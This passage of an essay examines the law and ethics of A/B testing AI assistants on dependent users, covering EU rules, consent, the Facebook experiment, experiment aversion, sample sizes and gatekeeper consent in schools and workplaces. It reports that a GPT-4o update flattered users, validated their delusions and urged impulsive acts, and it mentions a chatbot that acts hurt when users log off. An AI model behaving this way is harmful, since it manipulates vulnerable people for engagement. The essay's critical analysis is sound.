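The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), adopted in July 2026, extended Article 60 of the EU AI Act to some products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. It also added *Article 60a*, under which member states may allow real-world tests of AI in other regulated products, including machinery and vehicles. These tests still need consent and a plan agreed with the regulator. However, Article 60a doesn't carry over the registration duty or the requirement that outputs be reversible, perhaps because some physical injuries can't be reversed.

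### What applies now, and what it misses

Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026. They are meant to work alongside the main requirements for high-risk systems, but the July regulation postponed those to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For now, a provider can put a new hiring tool on the market without passing the Act's safety assessment, so it has little reason to use the Article 60 process.

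Even after 2027, consent will mainly be one of the conditions for an exemption that lets providers test AI systems that haven't yet passed their assessment. Once a system has passed, its provider doesn't need the exemption and, under the AI Act at least, doesn't need the participants' consent.

Article 60 permits tests only "before the placing on the market". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this means before a system first becomes available in the EU, so the article doesn't cover A/B tests on existing products. However, a regulator might treat a changed version as a new system if the change is a "substantial modification", which roughly means that it changes the system's intended purpose or affects whether it meets the standards. Turning a writing assistant into a tool for ranking job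 applicants could qualify, but shortening its summaries wouldn't.

A general assistant used for ordinary office work isn't on the high-risk list either, nor is a typical companion chatbot. The assistant could become high-risk if a company built it into a system for judging employees or marking exams.

Article 5 of the Act has applied to all these products since February 2025. It bans AI systems that seriously distort people's behaviour by manipulating them, or by exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Unlike Article 60, it protects people made vulnerable by poverty. But it forbids only the most harmful arms of an experiment and does not require users' consent.

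### Data protection and unequal power

The AI Act leaves the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in place. The GDPR governs the data a provider collects about people, which in an A/B test includes which version each person got and what they did. It requires a legal basis for using such data, and consent is one of six.

When a provider does rely on consent, the GDPR requires that consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Its preamble adds that people haven't consented freely if they can't refuse without detriment, and that consent shouldn't be a valid basis where there is a clear imbalance of power. The preamble's main example is a public authority, which could include a state university. European privacy regulators have the same doubt about consent given to employers, because workers may fear the consequences of saying no.

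If users must join the test or lose their accounts, their consent would almost certainly be invalid under the GDPR. Under the GDPR, regulators should also be suspicious when a company makes a service conditional on data it doesn't need to provide that service. Consent would probably be valid if users could refuse and keep the current version.

A provider that doubts whether its users can freely consent can instead rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that allows a company to use data for its own reasonable purposes, such as improving a product, if people's interests and rights don't outweigh them. The company must still tell people how it uses their data, and they can object. Doubts about consent under unequal power may therefore lead a provider not to ask its users at all. The balancing test should then protect dependent users, but the provider applies it first, and a regulator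 may never check the result.

For health data, legitimate interests alone isn't enough. A provider that analysed how people in distress responded to two versions of a chatbot would normally need their explicit consent or one of a few special exceptions, such as the one for scientific research. This may be EU law's strongest consent requirement for a live experiment on a general assistant, but it applies only to the use of the data. A provider that changed the chatbot's manner without recording anything about users' health might avoid the requirement, but would learn less about whether the change did harm.

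### An office worker in Germany and one in Ohio

Suppose a provider gives shorter summaries to a random 1% of its business users for two weeks without telling anyone. One of them is a clerk who processes insurance claims in Cologne, and another does the same job in Columbus, Ohio. Their employers chose the assistant and signed the contracts.

In Cologne, Articles 60 and 61 don't apply, because the assistant is already on the market and summarising claims isn't on the high-risk list. The GDPR does apply to the results. The employer normally decides how the assistant handles personal data, and the provider works on the employer's instructions. A provider that records the clerk's behaviour for its own experiment goes beyond that role, and needs its own legal basis and a notice that covers this use. It would probably choose legitimate interests, which wouldn't require the clerk's consent. It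 would have to be more careful with the files, which may describe customers' illnesses.

If the employer asked for consent instead, Germany's data protection act would require a court to consider how dependent the clerk is on the job when deciding whether the consent was free. Consent is more likely to be free if it brings the worker an advantage, or if worker and employer want the same thing. A test that might lighten the clerk's workload could meet that standard, but one that only cut the provider's computing costs couldn't. The company's works council, which employees elect to represent them, may also have a say. The clerk therefore has some rights over the data, but these laws give the clerk no right to keep getting the longer summaries.

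The clerk in Columbus has less protection. The provider pays for its own test, so the Common Rule doesn't apply. Gluck and Fryc's list of enacted chatbot laws includes none from Ohio, and the state's main consumer statute covers purchases for personal, family or household use. The FTC could act if the provider had promised the employer a stable version, or if the missing sentences caused serious losses. Only the FTC can enforce its statute, so the clerk could file a complaint but couldn't sue under it. The employer may have a contract claim if its lawyers negotiated for one.

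If the Ohio employer moved the job to Baltimore, Grimmelmann's argument would become available. The provider would reply that it was improving a product, not doing research, and would probably win. If it lost, it would have to submit its next test to an IRB, which could still decide that the clerk's consent wasn't needed.

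## Is a randomised test worse than changing the product for everyone?

Suppose the provider in Cologne and Columbus had skipped its experiment and given shorter summaries to every business customer at once. Hardly anyone would have called that research on people, yet a hundred times as many clerks would have had the worse version. Anyone who objects to the experiment has to identify a problem with it that giving everyone the shorter summaries wouldn't also cause on a larger scale.

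Facebook's experiment on emotional posts, the subject of the complaint in Maryland, is still the usual example of what companies shouldn't do. The journal PNAS published the results in June 2014. A month later its editor warned readers in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out.

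### A week of edited feeds

Facebook's News Feed already left out many posts, because people's friends write more than anyone can read and a ranking formula picks what to show. During the week-long experiment, Facebook changed the selection for 689,003 people who used the site in English. One group saw fewer posts containing a positive word, and another saw fewer containing a negative word. On each visit, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID. It might appear on the next visit, and the user could always see it on the friend's own page.

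Each test group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. The controls had to be separate because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% a negative one, so cutting a tenth of the positive posts removed about twice as many posts as cutting a tenth of the negative ones.

Software then counted the emotional words in people's own posts. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative words. Those who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction by a similar amount. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. Facebook could detect effects this small only because each of the four groups contained about 155,000 people who posted that week.

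The average effect was evidently trivial, but a tiny average can come from a tiny change in everyone or a serious change in a few people. The researchers counted words and did not check on anyone who was already depressed.

Critics of Facebook's emotional contagion paper objected mainly to the lack of consent and outside review, according to the *Emotional Contagion* section of Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*. The paper had treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Verma, the journal's editor, stood by the decision to publish because the Common Rule hadn't bound Facebook. Facebook and the lead author apologised. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) note in *Unexpected expectations* that the backlash surprised the researchers, the journal and Facebook.

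### The A/B illusion

Michelle Meyer, who studies research ethics and law, thinks that outrage at experiments run without consent is often confused. In a 2015 post for the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, Meyer argued that running an A/B test without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing A on everyone because of intuition. People notice the risk, uncertainty and imbalance of power in an experiment, but tend to overlook them when a powerful company makes an untested change for everyone. Meyer calls this the A/B illusion.

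Suppose a company may give everyone version A without asking, and may also give everyone version B. In a randomised test, each person gets one or the other, so nobody gets anything the company wasn't already entitled to give them, and the company learns which version is better.

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) describes a test by Pearson, which sells teaching software. Pearson randomly gave schools one of three versions of a mathematics and computer science program. Two versions showed students encouraging messages and the third did not. The press criticised Pearson for experimenting on students, but nobody seems to have minded the earlier software, which Pearson had built without such messages. In the test, students who got no messages attempted more problems. A company relying on instinct might have added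 the messages for everyone and made the program worse.

Students can't choose their school's software, so they resemble dependent users. Meyer (2019) argues in slides for a talk, *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, that organisations with "captive audiences", such as businesses, schools and governments, often have an ethical obligation to experiment. A hobbyist can switch to another chatbot after a bad update, but a clerk who has to use one at work can't, so the clerk has more need of a provider that finds out what an update does before everyone gets it.

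### Do people dislike experiments or bad versions?

Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies to find out how common the illusion is, with 5,873 people judging short stories. In the first, a hospital director wants to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of the safety steps for a procedure. Some participants read that the director printed the steps on doctors' badges, some that the director put them on posters, and some that the director assigned patients at random to one method or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), badges scored 3.93, posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

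The pattern recurred in most of the other stories. About 19% of participants objected to each of two ways of getting employees to enrol in retirement plans, and 37% objected to comparing them. A story about basic income showed no significant difference.

Consent accounted for part of the gap. The team analysed comments from four experiments. Of those who read about an A/B test, 18% complained that nobody had asked or informed the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone, even though none of the stories mentioned consent.

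*Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) reports six studies of corporate experiments. People who accepted every version in a test also accepted the test, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes or lack of consent. When they found one version unacceptable, they rejected the test too, but less strongly than they rejected that version.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, explain how the PNAS result could arise even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts. Serving everyone a dairy dessert upsets 30% of them, and so does serving everyone a peanut dessert, but handing out the two at random upsets 60%, because people in both groups might get the one they can't eat. The fair comparison is therefore between the experiment and each person's least favourite version.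 Participants in the PNAS studies had rated only one option each, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the missing ratings by pairing up participants, using a new survey. In the seven scenarios they re-analysed, the experiments' average rating was 3.48 and the least favourite versions' was 3.44. They thought the other two scenarios were unfair. In the hospital story, for example, only the director who runs the experiment is shown knowingly withholding one of two life-saving reminders.

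Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people rate two policies side by side with an experiment comparing them. In four of the five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below their own least favourite policy. Across all five, 37% rated it below both policies, but 37% ranked it the best of the three options.

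Later work supports this finding, with some doubt about how far it extends. In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public about medical experiments. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below their least favourite option, and 6% to 35% rated it above their favourite. They also mention separate work in which many people objected even when the scenario included asking for consent.

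Researchers in Denmark changed the wording, expanded the design and added more countries, and Aarhus BSS announced in *Researchers dismantle research bomb* that they had refuted the American finding of experiment aversion. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the Danish team's exact repeat of the original study reproduced its result. They add that the looser repeats changed so many things at once that nobody can tell why they failed.

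A sizeable minority of people probably dislike experiments as such, at least in some settings, but that doesn't settle whether they are right. Someone who wants consent for the test but not for the policy is being inconsistent, and can fix this either by dropping the demand for consent to the test or by demanding consent to the policy too. Meyer and colleagues accept that it is often reasonable to insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy. Their participants were judging stories about strangers, mostly in medicine and public policy, and had nothing to lose themselves.

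Meyer's argument also assumes that the company may give either version to everyone. Facebook could hardly have defended a permanent feed that hid friends' good news. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly argue that OkCupid's false match scores were objectionable whether or not they were part of a test. A company that couldn't justify launching a version can't justify testing it on the grounds that a launch would affect more people.

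### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small number of users before releasing it, much as Meyer would recommend. The test users liked it, but OpenAI had to withdraw it within days of launch.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

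OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and so did the A/B test. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but it didn't require models to pass a sycophancy test before launch. It launched the model despite the testers' impressions because of the positive signals from users.

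The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Engineers changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected users to find the change subtle.

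OpenAI had trained and then tested the model partly on users' approval, so a good result was likely even if the model had become worse in ways that users don't rate. For example, people seldom give a chatbot a thumbs-down for agreeing with them.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, cites four employees who said the winning version, known inside the company as HH, did well partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of the investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. The "usage patterns" that OpenAI compares in its A/B tests could easily include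 return rates.

Coming back is reasonable evidence that a product is useful if people can leave, but poor evidence if they depend on it. The clerk opens the assistant every morning however bad the summaries are, so the clerk's return rate wouldn't fall if they got worse. A lonely person may come back more often because the chatbot confirms a delusion or replaces their friends, and the provider would count that harm as a success. Time spent in the product is also poor evidence, since a clerk who has to check every summary against the file uses the software for longer.

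The version of ChatGPT that the comparison group used was also flawed. By March 2025, before the update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was getting emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. According to The Decoder, the March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and an A/B test can't reveal a fault that both versions share.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-launch checks, but it still cared about return visits. In October 2025 its head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company aimed to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In June 2026 a group of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

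### Changes with no control group

A/B tests seem to be useful, even though the GPT-4o update might suggest that they are useless or harmful. Three changes damaged Claude Code in spring 2026, and Anthropic doesn't mention trying any of them on a random sample of customers first.

The least familiar of the three changes was meant to make it cheaper to resume a conversation after a break. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. From 26 March, the software was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later step, so the assistant continued working with less and less record of why it had done things. Anthropic believes the bug also made people use up their allowances faster.

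| Change | Checks before release | What users heard | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (2025) | Offline evaluations, expert testers, small A/B test | No advance announcement, thin release notes | About 4 days |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | Internal evaluations and testing | A dialog box, then further notices | 34 days |
| Clearing of old reasoning in Claude Code | Code reviews, automated tests, use by staff | No announcement mentioned | 15 days |
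| Limits on reply length in Claude Code | Several weeks of internal testing | No announcement mentioned | 4 days |

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first its engineers struggled to tell them from normal variation in user feedback. A control group would have made that much easier. If Anthropic had given the new memory feature to a random 1% of customers, those customers would probably have complained more and used up their allowances faster than everyone else. It is less certain that a test would have revealed the problem with the lower default effort level, because users on that setting got faster answers, and a company that mainly measured speed might have called the change a success.

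Everyone who used Claude Code was exposed to at least some of these changes without consenting, yet few people would call the episode an unethical experiment. This is an example of Meyer's illusion, and it's hard to see why a clerk or a programmer should prefer a change made for everyone over a randomised test.

One real advantage of changing the product for everyone is that people can complain together. The GPT-4o update lasted only days because so many users saw the same flattery at once and said so in public. In a 1% test, an unhappy customer may conclude that they are imagining things, and the company may treat the complaint as noise. But complaining together protects people only from faults that many users notice, and a clerk who doesn't know that a summary is missing a sentence won't complain about it.

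### How many people a test needs

Rare, serious harms are the hardest to find. The Times reporters identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases weren't all caused by one update, and there must be others that the reporters never found. But ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so a small test could easily include nobody who had such a crisis.

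Statisticians have a rule of thumb for how large a test must be:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

Here n is the number of people needed in each arm, p is the usual rate of the harm, and δ is the smallest increase the company wants to detect. The measured difference between two arms varies by chance, with a typical error (the standard error) of √(2p(1 − p)/n). For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the true increase is δ, δ has to be about 2.8 times this error. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/δ², or about 16p(1 − p)/δ².

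Suppose 0.10% of dependent users would suffer some serious harm anyway during the weeks of a test, such as losing a job or having a mental health crisis, and a new version raises this to 0.12%. These rates are invented but plausible for a rare harm. With p = 0.001 and δ = 0.0002, the formula gives about 400,000 dependent users per group. Facebook's experiment had 155,000 people per group, which would have been too few to detect this increase.

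Suppose the service has 100 million users and 5 million of them depend on it. If the company gives the new version to 1% of all users, 50,000 dependent people receive it. About 50 of them would have been harmed anyway, and the new version harms about 10 more. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 10 between groups of this size.

| Plan | Dependent users given the new version | Extra people harmed | Chance of detecting it |
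|---|---|---|---|
| Test on 1% of users | 50,000 | About 10 | About 1 in 6 |
| Test on 8% of users | 400,000 | About 80 | About 4 in 5 |
| Launch for everyone | 5 million | About 1,000 | No control group |

The table assumes that the control arm is the same size as the test arm. If the company would otherwise launch the update, and cancels it whenever the test raises an alarm, even the 1% test reduces the expected number of people harmed from 1,000 to about 850. The 8% test reduces it to about 300. This illustrates Meyer's argument, since a company that refuses to run a test because it would harm 80 people may harm several hundred more by launching the update untested.

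This arithmetic assumes that the company would have launched anyway. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's good A/B result as its reason for overruling testers who had doubts. A weak test can do more harm than good if it makes a company more willing to release something. Microsoft's Copilot engineers warn that a loss may be real even if a test doesn't detect it, but a manager who wants to launch has a reason to forget this. *Power Analysis is Essential* (2025) urges experimenters to work out how large an effect must be for their test to detect it.

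Small tests can also overstate an effect. Kohavi (2026) re-examined an earlier study of website buttons that had reported a 55% effect from 919 visits. Three repeats, each with about two to three million users, found effects of less than 1%.

The numbers in the table are also optimistic because they apply only if the provider knows which users are dependent. If it doesn't, it has to compare everyone in the two arms. If the other 95% of users usually suffer the same harm at the same rate and the new version doesn't affect them, the overall rate rises from 0.100% to only 0.101%. Detecting that would take about 160 million people per arm, more than the service has.

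Second, harms can take months to appear. According to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, many medical trials need much longer follow-up than technology companies' A/B tests provide. If 0.10% were the annual rate and the harm were spread evenly over the year, a two-week test would catch only one twenty-sixth of it. The provider would then need over 10 million dependent users in each arm, but it has 5 million altogether. A stopping rule doesn't help if the harm is too rare or too slow for the company to notice.

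Real groups of dependent users may be smaller still. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. Even if OpenAI had enrolled all of them in a test, half in each arm, it could have reliably detected an increase in serious harm only if the rate rose from 0.10% to at least about 0.16%.

### What is left of the objection

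A randomised test is not worse than changing the product for everyone. If a provider may give every clerk shorter summaries, it may give them to one clerk in a hundred first, and clerks as a group will usually be better off for it. If the provider instead picked a version without testing, as a customer might demand, more people would bear the risk of a bad choice.

The objection about consent still holds, but it applies to the launch as well as the test, since the clerk agreed to neither. There is still a reason to care more about asking before a test. The provider has to keep the old version available for the control group anyway, so letting a reluctant clerk stay on it costs very little. After a launch, keeping it for everyone who says no could cost a lot for years. A provider therefore has less excuse for not offering a choice during a test than after a launch.

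People are also right to object to any version that the provider couldn't defend giving to everyone. A companion chatbot that acts hurt when its user logs off is still unacceptable if only 1% of users get it for a week.

Dependent users can object when a provider treats a test as proof of safety although it couldn't have detected harm to them. If Meyer is right that organisations owe their captive audiences experiments, those experiments should measure what these people could lose. For the clerk, that means comparing the number of mistakes in claims decided with each version of the summaries. Such mistakes are probably common enough for a test of reasonable size to detect.

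The provider can't rely on counting cases to detect rare harms such as mental health crises, so it has to read the conversations. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had noticed something in talking to it that the A/B test missed. A few experienced people reading a new version's replies to a distressed user could find a dangerous one on the first day, before the public sees it.

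## Can an employer, school or care provider agree on users' behalf?

The clerks in Cologne and Columbus did not agree to anything, but their employers signed contracts with the provider. Many dependent users are in the same position, where an institution buys the service, the provider experiments on it, and the users have accepted neither the contract nor the experiment. A provider that wants permission would much rather ask one manager than 5,000 clerks, so it matters how far the manager can agree on the clerks' behalf.

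Medical researchers have debated this question because of cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assign whole groups, such as schools, hospital wards or villages, to the arms of an experiment. If a town treats its water supply as part of a trial, residents cannot easily decline. Researchers have therefore turned to gatekeepers for permission. These are the institutions or officials that control access to a group or speak for it.

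### What a gatekeeper may decide

*What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials* (Gallo, Weijer and colleagues, 2012) traces the older view to researchers who suggested that when a treatment reaches a whole group at once, the gatekeeper should accept or decline it for everyone. The UK's Medical Research Council adopted the idea but required gatekeepers to act only in the group's interests, avoid conflicts of interest and understand what members valued. Even so, the council conceded that a gatekeeper's agreement wasn't truly equivalent to individual consent.

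*The Ottawa Statement* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012), the main international guidance on cluster trials, recommends that gatekeepers should not consent on behalf of the individuals in their group. This is one of its 15 recommendations, which a panel of 19 experts approved. Deciding for someone else is normally legitimate when that person can't decide and the substitute knows their values well enough to choose as they would. A daughter deciding for a father with dementia may meet both conditions, but a manager deciding for 5,000 clerks meets neither, because the clerks are competent adults and the manager has never met most of them.

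A gatekeeper can still give permission for the institution. A school principal, for example, can consider whether a trial would take up too much staff time or money, and whether teachers and students would be likely to join. Weijer and colleagues want researchers to get this permission when a trial could substantially affect the institution, and to get the participants' own consent as well. The gatekeeper can therefore refuse a trial for the whole institution but can't consent on participants' behalf. Similarly, the US commanders can't volunteer a soldier for a study, though they can block it.

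The gatekeeper's job must also include the authority to make this kind of decision, and the members must recognise that authority. Clerks generally accept that a manager chooses the software, but they may not accept that the manager can enrol them in a supplier's experiment.

If asking individuals isn't feasible, Weijer and colleagues say researchers should apply to an ethics committee for a waiver of consent, which it can grant only when the risk is minimal. A manager's signature doesn't replace the waiver. Weijer and colleagues also warn against randomising whole groups in the mistaken belief that this avoids the need for consent. An AI provider has less excuse for skipping consent than a researcher treating a town's water, because it can ask the user of every account and give different versions to people at neighbouring desks.

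Meyer's argument works when an employer is trying two versions of a tool to see which helps its own staff process claims. Employers routinely change their staff's tools without asking, and one that could order shorter summaries for every clerk can also agree to try them on a few. The argument is much weaker when the provider wants to find out how much computing it can save. An employment contract gives the employer authority over the clerk's work, and it's hard to see how that includes lending the clerk to another company as a test subject.

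### Schools and universities

An employer, school or care provider can't protect users from an experiment it hasn't been told about. *Pearson Tested 'Social-Psychological' Messages in Learning Software, With Mixed Results* (Herold, 2018) describes the Pearson experiment that Meyer and colleagues discuss. In spring 2017 Pearson randomly assigned 165 American colleges and universities to different versions of MyLab Programming, which 9,298 of their students were using to learn to code. Pearson didn't ask the colleges or the students for permission.

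One version of the software showed messages about effort, such as "No one is born a great programmer." Another told students that some people had tried a question 26 times. Students who got no messages attempted 212 problems on average, against 174 for those told about effort and 156 for those told about other people's attempts. But the students told about effort completed more of the problems they started and were more likely to solve problems they had first got wrong. Kristen DiCerbo, then Pearson's vice president for learning research, said that differences in how instructors used the software might also explain the results.

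DiCerbo called the experiment part of Pearson's product-improvement process, an early check before releasing the messages to everyone. That is a fair reason to run a test, but it doesn't explain why Pearson kept it secret. The colleges couldn't warn instructors that a drop in completed exercises might come from the software. The colleges gained nothing from the trial while it ran, whereas Pearson learned about its product and got a conference paper. Students couldn't refuse to take part without giving up software their course used. The harm was probably slight, though instructors who graded on the number of exercises attempted could have given some students lower marks because of the version their college got.

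Pearson would have needed to send 165 emails to ask the colleges first. It could then have asked them to tell their students, and it could have let any student turn the messages off.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the US student privacy law, would have given the colleges some say over the data. A college normally needs a student's written consent before it discloses identifiable education records, and for younger pupils the parents must consent. One exception covers companies doing work that the institution would otherwise give its own staff, if the institution keeps direct control over how the companies use the records. Another covers studies done for the institution to improve teaching, under a written agreement. Both depend on the institution knowing what the company is doing, so a secret experiment fits neither very well. But a company can avoid FERPA by removing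 everything that identifies the students.

The law goes further for children under 13. US websites generally need a parent's consent to collect these children's personal information, but the FTC has long let schools consent in the parents' place, provided the company uses the information only for the school's benefit and not for other commercial purposes. A test of which tutor teaches fractions better might meet this condition, but a test of which tutor sells more subscriptions wouldn't. Like FERPA, the rule protects the child's data and doesn't control what the tutor says to the child.

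Recent trials of AI tutors have handled consent much more carefully than Pearson did. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students aged 13 or over at 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classes within each school and grade to use Gemini, Google's AI assistant, in two of their four weekly lessons. The country's education ministry authorised the trial and a national ethics committee approved it. Google and its partner, Fab AI, also got consent from parents and teachers and assent from the students. They therefore had both the gatekeeper's permission and the individuals' agreement, as Weijer and colleagues recommend.

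The ministry and the schools knew a lot about the trial. Google had trained the teachers, who planned the lessons themselves, and an outside firm set the tests. The schools also gained, because students in the Gemini classes improved by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than the others. Google got evidence for a product it promotes to schools everywhere. But students who started with stronger mathematics skills benefited more, so the average gain that would please a ministry may matter little to the parents of a struggling child. This is one reason a gatekeeper's interests can differ from those of the people it speaks for.

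Refusal is also harder to put into practice in a classroom. Students shared devices in pairs and then discussed the lesson as a class, so a student whose parents said no would presumably still have sat in the room while everyone else worked with Gemini. The product also changed after families agreed in October, because Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with 3.0 Pro in November. The researchers kept the change because ordinary classrooms also get the newest version. That makes the results more realistic, but it means families had agreed to Gemini in general rather than to a particular model.

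Other trials rely on the headteacher's consent. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, tested an AI tutor called Medly on English pupils revising for science exams. Headteachers gave consent, and the protocol went through internal ethics review and independent academic review. The researchers explain that the activities were low-risk and routine, and that asking parents to opt in can bias a study because some families are less likely to return the form. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 644 took the last. Pupils in the Medly arm did better on average than those in the control arm, who revised with other materials.

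A headteacher's permission is not the pupils' consent, even though the bias is a real problem. It would be clearer to say that reviewers judged the trial safe enough to run without individual consent, and that the headteachers let it into their schools. This wording makes the reviewers responsible for judging the risk. Even with parents left out, the researchers' data were incomplete, because 30.7% of the pupils never took the final test.

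Letting families opt out would lose fewer participants than asking them to opt in. *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026) describes a study of AI-personalised mathematics problems in which US parents could remove their child's data. The parents of 13 students did so and the parents of 521 did not. The parents of only 197 students opted in to sharing more information. Failing to opt out doesn't amount to consent, since some parents surely never read the letter, but an opt-out at least lets families who object refuse.

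Many school studies let students refuse to share their data but not opt out of the lesson itself. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), the researchers randomised whole courses and kept AI access the same for every student in a course. Students decided only whether the researchers could use their data, and on average 79.4% of a class agreed. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) describes a high school where homework with AI feedback was compulsory over the winter break. The researchers promised that refusing to share data would have no academic consequences, and they also obtained parents' consent.

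This division is reasonable when the lesson is one a teacher could properly set anyway. It protects students against misuse of their data but not against a bad tutor, so the school has to check the tutor before the trial starts.

Researchers can also ask teenagers for consent directly without spoiling the experiment. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial by Google and Eedi, a mathematics platform, at five UK schools. All 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, gave informed consent after learning that their tutors might use AI. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages, and in others a Google model drafted them for a human tutor to approve or change. Both looked the same to the pupils, so they didn't know which kind of help they were getting. The review was the trial's weak point because it came from an ethics committee at Google DeepMind, the part of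 Google that develops its models.

Sometimes the gatekeeper is a national government. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes a 12-month randomised trial with Estonia, involving about 20,000 upper-secondary students. Discussing a proposed rule on AI in schools, Mirjam Reinthal told a committee of the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, that the school decides why it processes data and is therefore legally responsible for it. Estonia's data protection authority, AKI (2026), advises schools to check their contract with an app's provider, the legal basis for using the data, and whether the data leaves the country. These checks are sensible, but a headteacher is badly placed to negotiate the terms with OpenAI, while a ministry can do so once for every school.

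### Workplaces

Employers have mostly used randomised trials to find out whether AI assistants are worth having. Microsoft tested GitHub Copilot on its own software developers from September 2022. It emailed a randomly chosen half of them an offer of the tool, describing it as a way to be more productive. Developers could ignore the offer, and many did. Microsoft compared this group's output with that of the other half, who got no message about the study and so could not refuse the comparison.

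Microsoft was both the provider and the employer in this trial, so no separate employer could object. In a later six-month experiment, 66 companies let researchers give randomly chosen staff an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. The companies could learn whether the assistant saved time before paying for it more widely, and Microsoft got evidence about a product it was selling. About a fifth of the workers offered the assistant didn't use it in the second half of the experiment, so workers could evidently decline to use it. Refusing to be measured would be harder, because the software people use for email and meetings records what they do whether or not they have the assistant.

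These trials added a tool, and a worker who ignored it could carry on as before. A test that changes an assistant the job already requires is harder to refuse. Workers also need to know what their manager will see. If clerks randomly assigned shorter summaries make more mistakes, and the employer sees each clerk's error rate but not which version they had, a clerk could lose a bonus because of the assignment.

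Weijer and colleagues ask ethics committees to pay special attention to recruitment, privacy and consent when people's position in a hierarchy makes it harder to choose freely. One way is to involve someone other than the boss. Gallo and colleagues list three workplace trials that differed in whom they involved. In a Swedish trial, managers and personnel departments identified the workers and gave permission to randomise, and the published report mentions no individual consent. Researchers in an American trial consulted an employee advisory board. In a trial at US fire stations, department chiefs and union representatives gave permission, and the firefighters also consented individually.

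German law gives employees' representatives much more power than an advisory board has. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces or uses technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts read this broadly, so the rule generally covers any technology that can monitor employees in this way, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. An employer would normally need agreement to use an assistant that logs each clerk's prompts and shows them to an administrator.

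In January 2024 the labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts in a web browser, because the employer couldn't see what they did there. A provider's test might fall outside the works council's right for the same reason if only the provider sees the results. The council also negotiates with the employer, not the provider, but it can use the original agreement on the assistant to insist that the employer's contract with the provider bars unannounced tests or keeps test results from managers.

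A works council fits the Ottawa conditions for a gatekeeper better than a manager does. Employees elect it, so they're more likely to recognise its authority, and it gains nothing if the provider saves money on computing. It still can't consent for the clerk. Most of the staff may be happy with shorter summaries while the few who handle complicated injury claims are not. The Ohio clerk has no works council, but a union, if there is one, may be able to bargain over the same points.

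### Clinics and support services

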